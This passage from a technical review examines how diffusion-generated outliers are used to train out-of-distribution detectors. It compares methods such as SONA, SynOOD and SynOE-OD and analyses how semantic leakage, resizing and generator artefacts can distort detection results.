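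SONA decides which parts of the picture to change by comparing the network's noise predictions with and without a prompt. For a noisy latent $z_t$ and a prompt $c$, the difference is

$$\psi(z_t, c) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t).$$

Where this difference is large, the prompt strongly affects what the model draws. Where it is close to zero, the model would draw much the same thing without the prompt. With the known class name as the prompt, the large values should therefore mark the object and the small values the background. The method handles each training image as follows:

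1. Encode the image as a latent, pick a random step between 1 and 50, and add the amount of noise that belongs to that step.
2. Predict the noise with an empty prompt, with the known class name $c_{\text{ID}}$, and with an outside name $c_{\text{OOD}}$.
3. Build a mask $M_S(c)$ for each prompt that covers the largest values of $|\psi|$, and a mask $M_N$ that covers the smallest values for the known class.
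4. Combine the differences into one correction:
$$\Delta = -M_S(c_{\text{ID}}) \odot \psi(c_{\text{ID}}) + M_N \odot \psi(c_{\text{ID}}) + M_S(c_{\text{OOD}}) \odot (1 - M_N) \odot \psi(c_{\text{OOD}}).$$
5. Add $s\Delta$ to the prediction made with the empty prompt, with $s = 10$, and remove some noise.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no noise remains, then decode the latent.

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the masks are 1 where they apply and 0 elsewhere. The first term of the correction removes the known class, the second is meant to preserve its background, and the third adds the new class. The factor $(1 - M_N)$ stops the new class from spreading into the background.

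Yoon and colleagues illustrate the process with a photograph of a barn and the outside name "airliner". The table applies the formula to three parts of such a picture, using invented numbers and assuming that each mask covers a fifth of the latent.

| Part of the picture | ψ for "barn" | ψ for "airliner" | Correction, sΔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barn wall | 0.06 (largest fifth) | −0.04 (largest fifth) | −1.0 |
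| Sky beside the barn | 0.001 (smallest fifth) | 0.05 (largest fifth) | 0.01 |
| Field in front | 0.02 (neither) | 0.01 (neither) | 0 |

At the wall, the correction pushes away from "barn" and towards "airliner". In the sky, the prompt "airliner" would have added 0.5 without the extra factor, but now adds nothing. The field gets no correction, so its resemblance to the original depends on how much of the photograph remains in the noisy starting latent. If the random step is close to 50, very little remains.

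The background term acts only where $|\psi|$ is smallest, so it can change the latent only slightly at each step. One would expect it to matter less than the other two terms.

The paper defines the mask threshold as the λ-th percentile of $|\psi|$ and sets λ to 0.2. Taken literally, this definition would make both masks cover 80% of the latent and overlap, although the paper describes them as non-overlapping. The sensible reading is that they cover the top and bottom 20%. The paper cites earlier work in which the top 1–5% of values capture the object, but its own tests use λ from 0.1 to 0.25, where the choice made little difference.

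### What SONA gained, and where

Yoon and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes. They took the outside class names from the other 800 and made one outlier from each training image. Every column of the table except the last gives AUROC, and SONA's values are averages over five runs.

| Training outliers | SSB-Hard | NINCO | Far-OOD average | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
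| None (energy score) | 79.83 | 86.17 | 90.86 | 86.37 |
| Real photographs of the other 800 classes | 82.34 | 87.35 | 89.02 | 85.82 |
| VOS | 79.68 | 85.35 | 91.00 | 86.23 |
| Dream-OOD | 75.89 | 85.36 | 92.29 | 85.79 |
| SONA | 87.01 | 89.76 | 95.87 | 86.64 |

Dream-OOD improved far-OOD detection but did worse than training without outliers on both near-OOD sets, SSB-Hard and NINCO. SONA improved detection on SSB-Hard by 7.2 points and on NINCO by 3.6, and keeping the backgrounds of the real images did not visibly hurt far-OOD detection.

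The comparison with real photographs is the most useful for judging the argument about nuisance. SONA's prompts and the real photographs cover the same 800 classes, but SONA's edited images gave a higher AUROC on every test set. The edited images largely keep the backgrounds of the known images, whereas real photographs of other classes have their own. The gap can't be attributed to the background alone, because the edited images also contain half-changed objects that no photograph would show.

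SONA's loss explains another part of the gap. Besides the usual term for outliers, it has one that reduces the mutual information between the features of an outlier and those of its source photograph, meaning how much one reveals about the other. Without this term, the near-OOD average was 87.19%, compared with 88.38% with it and 84.84% for real photographs. About a third of SONA's lead over real photographs therefore comes from the loss. (The paper's formula for the usual term lacks a logarithm. As printed, it adds up probabilities that always sum to one, so it would have no effect on training.)

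Yoon and colleagues also measured the three parts of the correction separately. "Uniform guidance" means applying the prompt to the whole picture without masks.

| Correction | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guidance | 82.85 | 91.19 |
| Remove the known class | 83.74 | 93.42 |
| Remove it and add the new class, background included | 82.57 | 93.89 |
| Remove it and add the new class, except in the background | 84.56 | 94.21 |
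| All of the above, plus the background term | 88.38 | 95.87 |

On near-OOD images, uniform guidance was only slightly better than training without outliers, which the paper reports at 82.5%. Letting the new class spread into the background lowered the result by two points, which supports preserving nuisance. The background term then added 3.8 points, more than the other parts combined. This is hard to explain, given how little the term can change at each step. Small changes in the same direction may add up over the steps, but it would be worth checking whether the code matches the formula.

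The choice of outside names mattered little. Near-OOD AUROC was 88.38% with names close to the known class, 87.31% with distant names, and 87.33% with prompts from LAION, a web collection of captioned images. Du and colleagues, by contrast, found that leftover class names made detection on ImageNet-100 worse. The name apparently matters less when the picture starts from a real photograph.

SONA also did well on other known data, though its lead varied. On the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes, its near-OOD AUROC was 85.32%, against 82.65% for real outliers and 77.03% for Dream-OOD. With some North American bird species as the known classes and others as OOD, it scored 77% to 79%, about three points above the best post-hoc detector. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, SONA scored 99.38% on house numbers but only 84.07% on Tiny ImageNet, slightly above a plain k-NN score (83.34%). For CIFAR-100,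 it used the ten CIFAR-10 classes as outside names. One of these is "truck", and CIFAR-100 includes "pickup truck", so some edits may have produced known objects.

Yoon and colleagues ran a harder test of the nuisance argument by adding corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and newly collected photographs of the 200 known classes to the in-distribution test images. A detector that relied only on the object should accept these despite their unfamiliar styles. SONA's near-OOD AUROC fell from 88.38% to 58.22%, which was still the best of the methods they tried (the energy score got 50.51%) but only a little above chance. Part of the drop comes from the classifier, which identified the class correctly in only about 44% of these images. Still, training on SONA's outliers evidently doesn't stop a detector from responding to style.

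### Repainting a photograph with words for its background

SynOOD, from *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, takes its prompts from the photograph. LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, lists what the photograph contains apart from its main object. For a panda, the list might be bamboo, tourist, leaf and railing. A diffusion model then repaints the photograph with these words as the prompt, so the background elements gradually replace the panda.

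SynOOD's generator is a version of Stable Diffusion built for in-painting, which means filling in a masked part of a picture. The mask initially covers the whole picture, so nobody has to outline the object. Some of the original picture remains because the method adds only part of the usual noise. Its strength setting is 0.6, which in the usual implementation means running 12 of the 20 denoising steps.

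An ordinary ResNet-50 then computes an energy score for the repainted picture. SynOOD adjusts the random starting noise, repaints the photograph from the adjusted noise, and does this three times, whereas GOOD adjusts the picture during denoising. Computing exactly how a change in the starting noise affects the finished picture would require going back through every denoising step. SynOOD replaces that part of the calculation with a constant, which avoids most of the computation but makes the direction of each adjustment approximate.

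The printed loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = m_{\text{out}} - \tau \log \sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{g_i(x)/\tau},$$

where the $g_i$ are the classifier's logits, $\tau$ is a temperature and $m_{\text{out}}$ is a constant. Since the energy is minus the logarithmic term, this equals $m_{\text{out}}$ plus the energy. Reducing it would lower the energy and make the picture look more familiar to the classifier, which is the opposite of the stated aim. A plus sign in place of the minus would fix it. The formula is probably a misprint, as in GOOD's appendix, but anyone who copies it should check it against the released code.

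The sample pictures include an hourglass that became a scene of sky, clouds and vines, and lipsticks that became flowers. Both are clearly outliers. A third picture shows the parts of a cheeseburger lying separately against the original background, and whether it is an outlier depends on whether a dismantled cheeseburger still counts as a cheeseburger.

SynOOD uses the pictures to improve a detector based on CLIP instead of a classifier that accepts only pixels. The starting point is NegLabel, which compares an image with the known class names $\mathcal{Y}$ and with about 11,000 other words $\mathcal{Y}^-$, the negative labels. Its score is

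$$S(x) = \frac{\text{sim}(x, \mathcal{Y})}{\text{sim}(x, \mathcal{Y}) + \text{sim}(x, \mathcal{Y}^-)},$$

where sim adds up the CLIP similarities to all the words in a list. If the known names total 6 and the negative labels 2, the score is 0.75. The detector flags images with low scores.

CLIP first assigns each repainted picture its closest negative label. Training then has two stages. The first keeps CLIP's image encoder fixed and trains only a small projection layer on top of it to move each repainted picture towards its negative label. This stage uses 50,000 repainted pictures and their originals. The second stage adjusts the text vectors of about half the negative labels to fit the repainted pictures. The table gives averages over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known data.

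| Training of the CLIP detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (NegLabel) | 25.40 | 94.21 |
| Projection, pictures prompted with negative labels | 22.59 | 94.85 |
| Projection, repainted photographs | 17.29 | 96.21 |
| Projection and text vectors, pictures prompted with negative labels | 21.93 | 95.01 |
| Projection and text vectors, repainted photographs | 14.27 | 97.01 |

With both stages of training, repainted photographs gave an FPR95 7.7 points lower than images that Stable Diffusion generated from a negative label alone. The table has no row for repainted photographs without the energy adjustments, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from starting with a real photograph.

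The main reported improvement of 11.13 points is relative to NegLabel. CSP, a newer CLIP-based detector in the same comparison, had an FPR95 of 17.51%, so the lead over the best earlier method is about three points. Nearly all of the gain over NegLabel comes from two test sets, Places (35.59% to 12.12%) and Textures (43.56% to 22.94%). The result on SUN, also a set of scene photographs, hardly changed (20.53% to 20.46%). The paper credits the method's handling of varied scenes and textures, but that doesn't explain why results improved on Places and not on SUN.

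SynOOD's gain on near-OOD images was small. On OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, AUROC rose from 75.47% for NegLabel to 77.55%, and FPR95 remained above 71%. Several detectors trained on all of ImageNet do better, with AUROC as high as 82.16%. The paper attributes this gap to training data, since SynOOD uses 50,000 ImageNet photographs and those detectors use over 1.2 million. The prompts may be another reason. Replacing a panda with bamboo teaches the detector to distinguish pandas from bamboo, but near-OOD images typically contain a similar animal.

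### Painting unfamiliar objects into street scenes

An object detector has to box each object, so a single outlier label for the whole image is of little use to it. Detectors also learn to ignore unfamiliar objects, because their training treats everything without a label as background. Methods like VOS score the boxes that a detector proposes, so they can't flag a sofa on the road if the detector never proposes a box around it.

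*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) describes SynOE-OD, which paints unfamiliar objects into driving scenes and trains the detector to find them as one extra class.

1. ChatGPT lists objects that would be unusual in a street scene. The list has 90 entries, including alligator, penguin, sofa and vacuum cleaner.
2. The method picks a known object, such as a car, or an empty stretch of road.
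3. Stable Diffusion repaints a crop around that place with an object from the list, and the method pastes the crop back into the scene.
4. Grounding DINO, the text-guided detector that FodFoM also uses, looks for the new object in the crop and draws a tight box around it.
5. The detector trains on the original labels together with the new boxes.

For the NuImages driving dataset, this gave 10,702 images with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 outliers. Ilyas and colleagues tested the detectors on OoDIS, a benchmark of real street photographs with unusual objects. FPR95 and AUROC don't apply because known and unknown objects appear in the same picture, so the team reports average precision (AP). AP is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and draws fewer false boxes, and it is averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how well the boxes fit.

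| Detector | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method, prompted with text and not retrained | 48.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| DINO-DETR with a ResNet-50, trained on outliers | 48.8 | 26.9 | 35.3 |
| DINO-DETR with a larger network, trained on outliers | 57.6 | 25.7 | 35.9 |
| Grounding DINO, trained on outliers | 55.6 | 29.4 | 39.2 |

The last row shows that the outliers helped even Grounding DINO, which can already look for any object named in a prompt. DINO-DETR has a fixed list of classes, and nearly all of its ability to find unfamiliar objects comes from the outliers. Without them, the ResNet-50 version trained on NuImages had an AP of 12.0 on RoadObstacle. VOS, also trained on NuImages, found 2.9% of the unfamiliar objects in RoadObstacle, while SynOE-OD found 85.2%. SynOE-OD also drew many false boxes. It had 471 false boxes and 474 correct ones on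 RoadObstacle, and 2,565 false boxes and 1,245 correct ones on another test set, LostAndFound.

Some of the listed objects also appear in the test images, which could have inflated the results. Ilyas and colleagues removed those 20 objects and retrained. DINO-DETR's AP fell by at most 1.5 points, compared with up to 0.5 points when they removed 20 objects that appear in none of the test sets. Grounding DINO's AP fell more on LostAndFound, but removing the objects absent from the test sets lowered it about as much (4.1 points) as removing those present (3.6). The results therefore seem to depend more on the variety of the list than on whether it includes the test objects.

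Adding outliers lowered average AP on the known classes from 40.8 to 38.8. Most of the loss was in rare classes whose objects the method had painted over, such as bicycles (down 3.5). Using only a quarter of the outliers nearly eliminated this loss and still gave an AP of 46.4 on RoadObstacle, compared with 48.7 for all of them, so a quarter seems a better starting point.

### Remains of the old object, loose boxes and seams

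Ilyas and colleagues report the failures of editing in the most detail. Sometimes Stable Diffusion replaces a car with another car despite the prompt. This happened to 1,307 (13%) of the 9,952 cars that the method tried to replace. Checking only that the region contains an object would miss this failure, because the region still contains a car. They therefore use Grounding DINO to choose between the new name and the old one, for example "penguin" and "car", and restore the original picture if the result is "car". This raised AP for cars from 51.0 to 54.7. In other places, mostly on empty road, Stable Diffusion paints nothing recognisable, and they delete the box.

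A poorly fitting box does even more damage. A penguin 40 pixels wide and 80 high covers only 16% of a car's 200-by-100-pixel box. The detector's AP on RoadObstacle was 1.3 when it was trained with the original boxes and 46.9 with the tight ones. Leaving painted objects unlabelled also lowered AP. When the 20 objects that also occur in the test sets stayed in the pictures without labels, AP on RoadAnomaly fell by 6.0 points for DINO-DETR and 9.2 for Grounding DINO, presumably because the detector learned to treat them as background.

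SONA has no comparable check, and Yoon and colleagues don't count how many of its outliers still show the original class. The setup makes such outliers likely because it draws the starting step uniformly from 1 to 50, so one picture in ten gets five steps of noise or fewer. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that stopping the noise early under ordinary guidance leaves a picture almost identical to the original, but they argue that subtracting the known class prevents this.

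One of their experiments suggests the number could be substantial. They propose SONA's pictures as a new near-OOD test set because existing detectors do worse on them than on SSB-Hard or NINCO. The softmax score, for example, has an average AUROC of 83.3% on those two sets and 66.3% on SONA's pictures. Subtle changes would lower the AUROC, but so would pictures in which nothing important changed. If half of the pictures were indistinguishable from known images (an AUROC of 50%) and the detector reached 83.3% on the rest, the overall AUROC would be 66.7%. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

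Some classes have no separate background to preserve. Yoon and colleagues list cliffs, lakesides, icebergs and sand dunes as difficult cases because the scenery itself defines the class. They write that perfect replacement isn't their goal and that "natural corruptions" are enough. But a slightly corrupted image of a cliff probably still shows a cliff, so it wouldn't be an outlier.

Seams can also teach a detector to recognise the edit instead of the outlier. SynOE-OD repaints a crop larger than the object so that it blends in, and keeps the centres of the crops at least 512 pixels apart. Even a crop without a visible edge has passed through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder, which may leave faint traces that the surrounding photograph lacks. Because the method restores the failed edits, nearly every crop with such traces contains an outlier, and a detector could learn to detect the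 traces. The results on real obstacles show that it learned more than that. In SONA and SynOOD, the whole picture passes through the decoder, so every outlier may carry the traces and no known image does. Neither paper tests for this, though passing the known images through the same encoder and decoder would be one way to do so.

Editing may also fail outside ordinary photography. Mirzaei and colleagues tried DreamBooth, which teaches Stable Diffusion a subject from a few example pictures, and found that the generated images were very far from the known data. They suggest that Stable Diffusion is biased towards the natural images and portraits that dominate its training data. An edited brain scan might then differ from a real one in every respect, which would defeat the purpose of starting from a real scan.

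## Checking the outliers for known classes and image artefacts

Some generated outliers may show a known class, a fault called semantic leakage. They may also have artefacts, which are differences from real photographs that are unrelated to class. These arise because the images come from a generator and usually have to be shrunk to fit the classifier. Leakage trains the detector to be less confident on images it should accept. Artefacts let it reach a low training loss without learning what the known classes look like. Neither fault necessarily lowers accuracy on the known classes, so accuracy is a poor way to detect either fault.

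### What leakage does to the score

Dream-OOD, NCIS, BOOD and GOOD train the detector with essentially the same loss. The detector turns the classifier's energy into a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate that image x is in-distribution. The loss adds the average of −log D(x) over the ID images to the average of −log(1 − D(x)) over the outliers. If $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ are the densities of the two sets at x, the image contributes

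$$-p_{\text{in}}(x)\,\log D(x) \;-\; p_{\text{out}}(x)\,\log\big(1-D(x)\big).$$

The minimum lies where the derivative with respect to D is zero, which means $p_{\text{in}}/D = p_{\text{out}}/(1-D)$. Solving for D gives the best possible output:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

If no outlier looks like a leopard, $p_{\text{out}}$ is zero at a leopard photograph and the score is 1. Suppose instead that a fraction ε of the outliers show known classes, that those classes make up a fraction s of the ID data, and that these outliers look just like ID images of the same classes. At an image from one of those classes, the outlier density is ε/s times the ID density, so the score is 1/(1 + ε/s).

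| Share of outliers that leak | Where they fall, among 100 equal classes | Score of ID images in those classes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | All 100 classes | 0.91 |
| 10% | 20 classes | 0.67 |
| 10% | 5 classes | 0.33 |
| 10% | 1 class | 0.09 |
| 1% | 1 class | 0.50 |

Leakage spread evenly across the classes does little harm in this calculation, because it lowers every ID image's score to the same 0.91, and FPR95 and AUROC depend only on the ranking. Leakage concentrated in five classes is much worse, because any unfamiliar image with a score of 0.4 would rank above every image of those classes.

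FPR95 can hide this completely. Five classes out of 100 make up 5% of the ID images, and the threshold only has to accept the other 95%. A detector could therefore have an excellent FPR95 while flagging every leopard as OOD. Reporting the share of accepted images for each class would reveal the problem without further experiments.

Generating the same number of outliers from each class limits how much a class's score drops when some of its outliers still show that class. Dream-OOD makes 1,000 per class, so outliers generated from the leopard class make up 1% of all outliers, just as leopards make up 1% of the ID data. If half of them still show leopards, real leopards score 0.67, and if all of them do, 0.5. A class can fall below 0.5 only if outliers generated from other classes also show it. This can happen with BOOD, because it pushes features across the boundary into neighbouring classes,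 and one class may be the neighbour of several others.

These scores apply when the loss averages over ID images and outliers separately, as written. If an implementation averaged over both together, with twice as many outliers as ID images, the 0.91 would become 0.83 and the 0.33 would become 0.20.

The formula does not determine the score for images that neither set covers, such as most of the OOD test images. Their scores depend on how the network generalises.

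### BOOD's run without the push

Liao and colleagues trained one detector on outliers that should almost all be images of known classes. They made them by decoding the CIFAR-100 features closest to the decision boundary without pushing those features across it. The detector had an FPR95 of 99.61% and an AUROC of 7.83%. Its accuracy on the known classes was 76.51%, about a point below the 77.64% of full BOOD in the same comparison, so accuracy barely reflected the failure.

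The AUROC of 7.83% is strange because it is so far below chance. If the decoded pictures had matched the ID images exactly, the best score for every ID image would have been 0.5, and a detector that had learned nothing should have an AUROC near 50%. Instead, the detector ranked the OOD image as more familiar than the ID image in 92% of pairs. Liao and colleagues don't explain this result.

One possible explanation is that the network memorised the training photographs. It would then score those as familiar, but unseen photographs of the same classes might look more like the generated pictures than the training photographs and score as outliers. House numbers resemble neither set and could end up in between. Comparing the scores of training and test photographs would test this.

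A reversed sign in the evaluation could also explain BOOD's AUROC of 7.83%. Reversing the ranking gives 92.17%, which is higher than Dream-OOD's 90.15%. Such a high score is plausible even for outliers that show known classes, because Du and colleagues reached 87.09% with interpolated embeddings, which mostly remain in-distribution. The two experiments used the same network and the same known classes, but their reported results conflict on the effect of such outliers. BOOD's run is therefore weak evidence of how much leakage harms detection, and of how few of BOOD's ordinary outliers leak.

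### Why a detector may learn "generated"

Image artefacts may explain why leaked outliers sometimes do little harm. The usual training set uses real photographs for the known classes and generated images for all the outliers.

| | Known class | Not a known class |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | In training | Only at test time |
| Generated picture | Not in training, except by leakage | In training |

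Nearly all the training images are either real photographs of familiar things or generated images of unfamiliar ones, so "unfamiliar" and "generated" almost always occur together. If the decoder leaves a trace that the network can recognise, as it may in edited photographs, $p_{\text{out}}$ is zero at every real photograph, and the best score there is 1 whatever the photograph shows. A detector that relied only on the trace would accept every real photograph of an unfamiliar thing.

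Published detectors do much better than that, so they must learn something else. But networks tend to use the easiest cue, and a trace present in every outlier is easier to learn than the difference between a leopard and a leopard-print boot.

The two faults also interact. If the trace perfectly distinguishes generated images from real ones, leaked leopards do no harm, because the detector can reject the generated leopards and still accept the real ones. Without the trace, the detector can no longer do this, and the leaked images lower the scores of real leopards as the formula predicts. It therefore makes sense to deal with leakage first. Someone who only removed the artefacts could see detection get worse and wrongly conclude that the artefacts had been useful.

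### The effect of resizing

Doorenbos and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that artefacts matter. Stable Diffusion usually generates images of 512 by 512 pixels, while a CIFAR-100 classifier takes 32 by 32, so each outlier has to shrink by a factor of 16 in each dimension. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one pixel from each 16 by 16 block. Bilinear resizing averages several neighbouring pixels, and the number depends on the implementation.

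Suppose the pixels in a block vary independently around the local brightness with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single pixel has that same deviation, the mean of four has a deviation of 0.05, and the mean of all 256 has a deviation of about 0.006. Neighbouring pixels in real pictures are similar, so the actual differences are smaller, but nearest-neighbour resizing still gives visibly rougher pictures, which a network can easily detect.

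| Outliers (6,400 in each run) | Resizing in training | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-OOD's embeddings and sampling | Nearest-neighbour | 48.8 |
| Dream-OOD's embeddings and sampling | Bilinear | 33.5 |
| NCIS | Bilinear | 18.6 |
| NCIS | Random choice of the two | 12.8 |

The two rows in each pair use outliers from the same method and differ only in resizing. Doorenbos and colleagues kept the resizing at test time fixed and saw large drops in performance when the training images were resized differently. They conclude that detectors rely more on low-level image statistics than on what a picture shows.

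Resizing can also distort the test results. CIFAR-100 images are already 32 by 32 pixels, while the photographs in test sets such as Places365 and Textures have to be shrunk, as the outliers do. A detector that has learned to recognise shrunken pictures would then catch those test images for the wrong reason, and resizing the outliers and test images the same way would help it do so. On Places365, NCIS had an FPR95 of 8.72%, compared with 70.85% for Dream-OOD and 82.05% for the energy score. Resizing may explain part of this gain, but it can't explain all of it, because NCIS also lowered FPR95 on house numbers from Dream-OOD's 58.75% to 14.43%, and those images are already 32 by 32 pixels too.

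The smaller gain on ImageNet-100 fits this suspicion, because its known and unfamiliar test images are both large photographs resized in the same way. Compared with the energy score, NCIS lowered the average FPR95 from 48.68% to 33.89% on ImageNet-100 and from 80.19% to 10.84% on CIFAR-100. However, the two datasets differ in many other ways.

Randomly choosing between the two resizing methods for the outliers doesn't rule out reliance on resizing artefacts either, because the CIFAR images aren't resized. The detector may have learned to ignore the resizing, as Doorenbos and colleagues intend, or to flag the artefacts of both methods. Enlarging the CIFAR images and shrinking them again with the same two methods would show which it learned.

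### Which checks the papers ran

The table covers the three methods that steer the generator through an embedding.

| Check | Dream-OOD | NCIS | BOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection before generation | Largest k-NN distance among the candidates | Low likelihood | Predicted class must change |
| Filter on finished pictures | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Human count of known classes | None reported | None reported | None reported |
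| Known-class pictures as outliers | Interpolated tokens, in effect | None reported | Features without the push |
| Generated known-class pictures as ID data | For ordinary classifiers only | None reported | None reported |
| Comparison of resizing methods | None reported | Yes | None reported |

Generated outliers still need to be checked for known classes, and filters can do most of the checking. Mirzaei and colleagues filter RODEO's images with CLIP, and Ilyas and colleagues check each painted object with Grounding DINO. In Ilyas and colleagues' scenes, 13% of cars remained cars, and no other class leaked into the outliers. Such leakage rates are rarely measured.

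### Filtering the finished pictures

Dream-OOD's k-NN selection works on embeddings, before any picture exists. It has no fixed threshold, because it simply keeps the best of several candidates, and it can't notice that the chosen embedding decoded into an ordinary hen. A filter on the finished pictures can use the same distance:

1. Prompt the generator with each known class name and make about 50 pictures per class.
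2. Compute their features with a classifier trained only on ID data, and measure the distance to the k-th nearest training feature.
3. Set the threshold so that 95% of these pictures fall below it.
4. Discard every outlier whose distance falls below the threshold.

Setting the threshold with real photographs would be simpler but riskier. Because of their artefacts, generated leopards probably lie further from the training data than real leopards do, so many would pass a threshold based on real ones.

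A CLIP filter compares each picture with the known class names and a broad list of other names, then adds up the probabilities of the known ones. Its threshold can be set using the same generated pictures. The exact value matters because, at CLIP's usual scaling, a difference of only 0.01 between a picture's similarities to two names splits the probability between them 73 to 27. If leopard is a known class, a filter that discards pictures with a known-class probability above 0.2 would keep a jaguar only if its similarity to "jaguar" were at least 0.014 higher than its similarity to "leopard".

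For CIFAR-100, the filter should run on each image after it is downsized to 32 by 32 pixels, since a jaguar may look like a leopard at that size. CLIP takes larger inputs, so the downsized image has to be enlarged again before filtering.

Both filters will also discard some genuine outliers, most likely the near ones, which are the most useful. The table covers a case where 10% of outliers leak onto five of 100 classes. It assumes that each filter catches 95% of the leaks and discards 20% of the genuine outliers, and that their errors are independent.

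| Rule for discarding a picture | Leaks among the remaining outliers | Genuine outliers lost | Score of the five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10% | 0% | 0.33 |
| One filter | 0.7% | 20% | 0.88 |
| Both filters flag it | 1.1% | 4% | 0.82 |
| Either filter flags it | 0.04% | 36% | 0.99 |

One imperfect filter already repairs most of the damage. Requiring both filters to agree discards fewer near outliers and is nearly as safe. The last rule means generating about 1.7 times as many images as are kept. Assuming that the filters err independently makes this rule look better than it is, because a very unusual leopard may well get past both.

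GOOD needs a different precaution, which is to measure the energy of its outliers with a second classifier of a different architecture. Gao and colleagues usefully compare the outliers' energies with those of ID validation images, but they measure energy with the classifier whose gradient raised it. That gradient could raise the energy of a picture that a person would still call a hen, through changes that affect only that classifier. The picture would then both show a known class and contain an artefact. A second classifier would expose such pictures, since their energy should drop back towards the ID range.

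### Looking at a sample

Someone should still look at the images, because a filter can't detect its own errors. If a random sample of 300 contains no known class, the leakage rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Doorenbos and colleagues print nine randomly chosen outliers for each dataset. This is more honest than hand-picking them, but nine clean images would still be compatible with a leakage rate of up to 28%.

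A sample drawn from all the outliers together can miss leakage concentrated in a few classes, which is the harmful kind. Checking ten pictures from each of 100 classes takes less than an hour and a half at five seconds per picture. If 30% of a class's outliers leak, ten pictures have a 97% chance of including at least one leak. If 10% leak, the chance is only 65%, so it makes sense to check extra pictures from the classes where the filters discarded the most outliers.

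Asking the viewer which known class a picture shows, with "none" as an option, is closer to what the detector has to learn than asking whether the picture looks odd. A hen in a strange posture may look odd but still belong to a known class. Mixing in some real photographs of known classes shows how often the viewer gets those wrong, which matters because images of 32 by 32 pixels can be hard to recognise. The viewer should also see a few dozen pictures that the filters discarded, to estimate how many good outliers the filters wrongly removed.

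### Synonyms, subtypes and parts

Checking outliers, whether with a filter or by eye, requires a clear definition of what counts as a known class, and class names are a poor guide. The 100 ImageNet classes that Du and colleagues use include missile, laptop, rifle, desk and dome. Among the other 900, "projectile, missile" and "notebook" (the computer) are synonyms of known classes, and "assault rifle" is a subtype of one. The 900 also include "desktop computer" and "mosque", although a desktop computer usually stands on a desk and many mosques have a dome.

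A single synonym for an ID class has a limited effect when there are 900 outlier names. At about 111 images per name, projectiles make up 0.11% of the outliers, while missiles make up 1% of the ID data, so real missiles score 0.90. Overlaps like this probably explain little of the poor result that Du and colleagues got with the leftover names on ImageNet-100.

Background objects can have a larger effect, because several names can produce the same object. If six names (monitor, keyboard, mouse and so on) all tend to produce a desk, they contribute 666 pictures with desks in them, and real desks would score 0.60. This overstates the effect, because the desk is rarely the main subject of those pictures. But in a home or an office, most images of desks given to a detector would also show them in the background.

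Someone has to make these decisions once for each set of known classes. For each class, the list should contain its synonyms, its subtypes and any part or companion the classifier should still recognise. The list is useful even for methods that don't prompt with words, because the CLIP filter uses it. If the broad list of other names includes "notebook", CLIP can match a leaked laptop image to that name, and the filter will keep the image as an outlier.

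### Known classes from the same generator

The way to find out whether a detector has learned "generated" is to show it generated pictures of known classes. A sensible test uses three sets of pictures that the detector has not trained on:

- real ID photographs, of which it should flag 5% at the usual threshold;
- the same photographs after a pass through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder, which adds the decoder's traces and changes almost nothing else;
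- new pictures of the known classes from the generator.

If the detector flags 5% of the first set and 40% of the second, it has learned to recognise traces left by the decoder. The third set is harder to interpret, because a detector might flag pictures generated from a class name because of their composition. Dream-ID's pictures of known classes resemble the originals more closely and would make a better control.

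Du and colleagues generated 100,000 images of known classes (Dream-ID) and 100,000 outliers (Dream-OOD) with the same version of Stable Diffusion, but used the Dream-ID images only to train ordinary classifiers. They could also have trained a detector with real photographs and Dream-ID images as ID data and Dream-OOD images as outliers. This would show how much of Dream-OOD's gain remains when the detector can no longer use traces of the generator to recognise outliers.

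Even with generated ID images added, the training set contains no real photographs of unfamiliar things, so a detector could learn to accept all real photographs and judge only generated images by their content. Passing every ID training image through the encoder and decoder removes this shortcut from training, but images in deployment won't have the traces this processing leaves, so the detector may behave differently there. A mixture of original and processed ID images is probably the best compromise. Testing on a few hundred real photographs of unfamiliar things, set aside for validation, would show whether it worked.

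Training on real outliers avoids the generator's traces. Du and colleagues compared 100,000 Dream-OOD images with 300,000 real images from outside the CIFAR-100 classes. Training on the real images gave an FPR95 of 54.32% and an AUROC of 91.34%, against 40.31% and 90.15% for Dream-OOD. The real images did better on AUROC but worse on FPR95, so the comparison doesn't show whether the traces help or hurt detection. The two sets also differ in content, which is why the controls above start from the same photographs.

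### Matching resolution and compression

The remaining differences come from how the researchers store and prepare the files. ImageNet photographs are JPEG files, and JPEG compression divides a picture into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and rounds off the fine detail in each, which leaves a faint grid. If the generated pictures are saved in a lossless format, the detector can learn to recognise them as outliers by the missing grid. Saving them as JPEGs, with quality settings drawn at random from those of the ID files, removes this difference.

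Du, Doorenbos, Liao and their colleagues don't report this step. Liao and colleagues say that 100,000 outliers for CIFAR-100 take up about 11.7 GB, or 117 KB per image. A lossless 512 by 512 photograph is usually several times larger, so BOOD's files probably went through lossy compression. Nothing suggests that anyone matched the compression quality to that of the ID data.

Resolution is harder to match for CIFAR-100, because shrinking images by a factor of 16 discards most of the generated detail. Gao and colleagues compared a 512-pixel generator with a different 128-pixel one. Switching to the 128-pixel generator lowered FPR95 on house numbers from 19.37% to 6.65% but raised it on Textures from 23.47% to 29.79%. They suggest that high detail helps with textures. Because the generators differ, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resizing.

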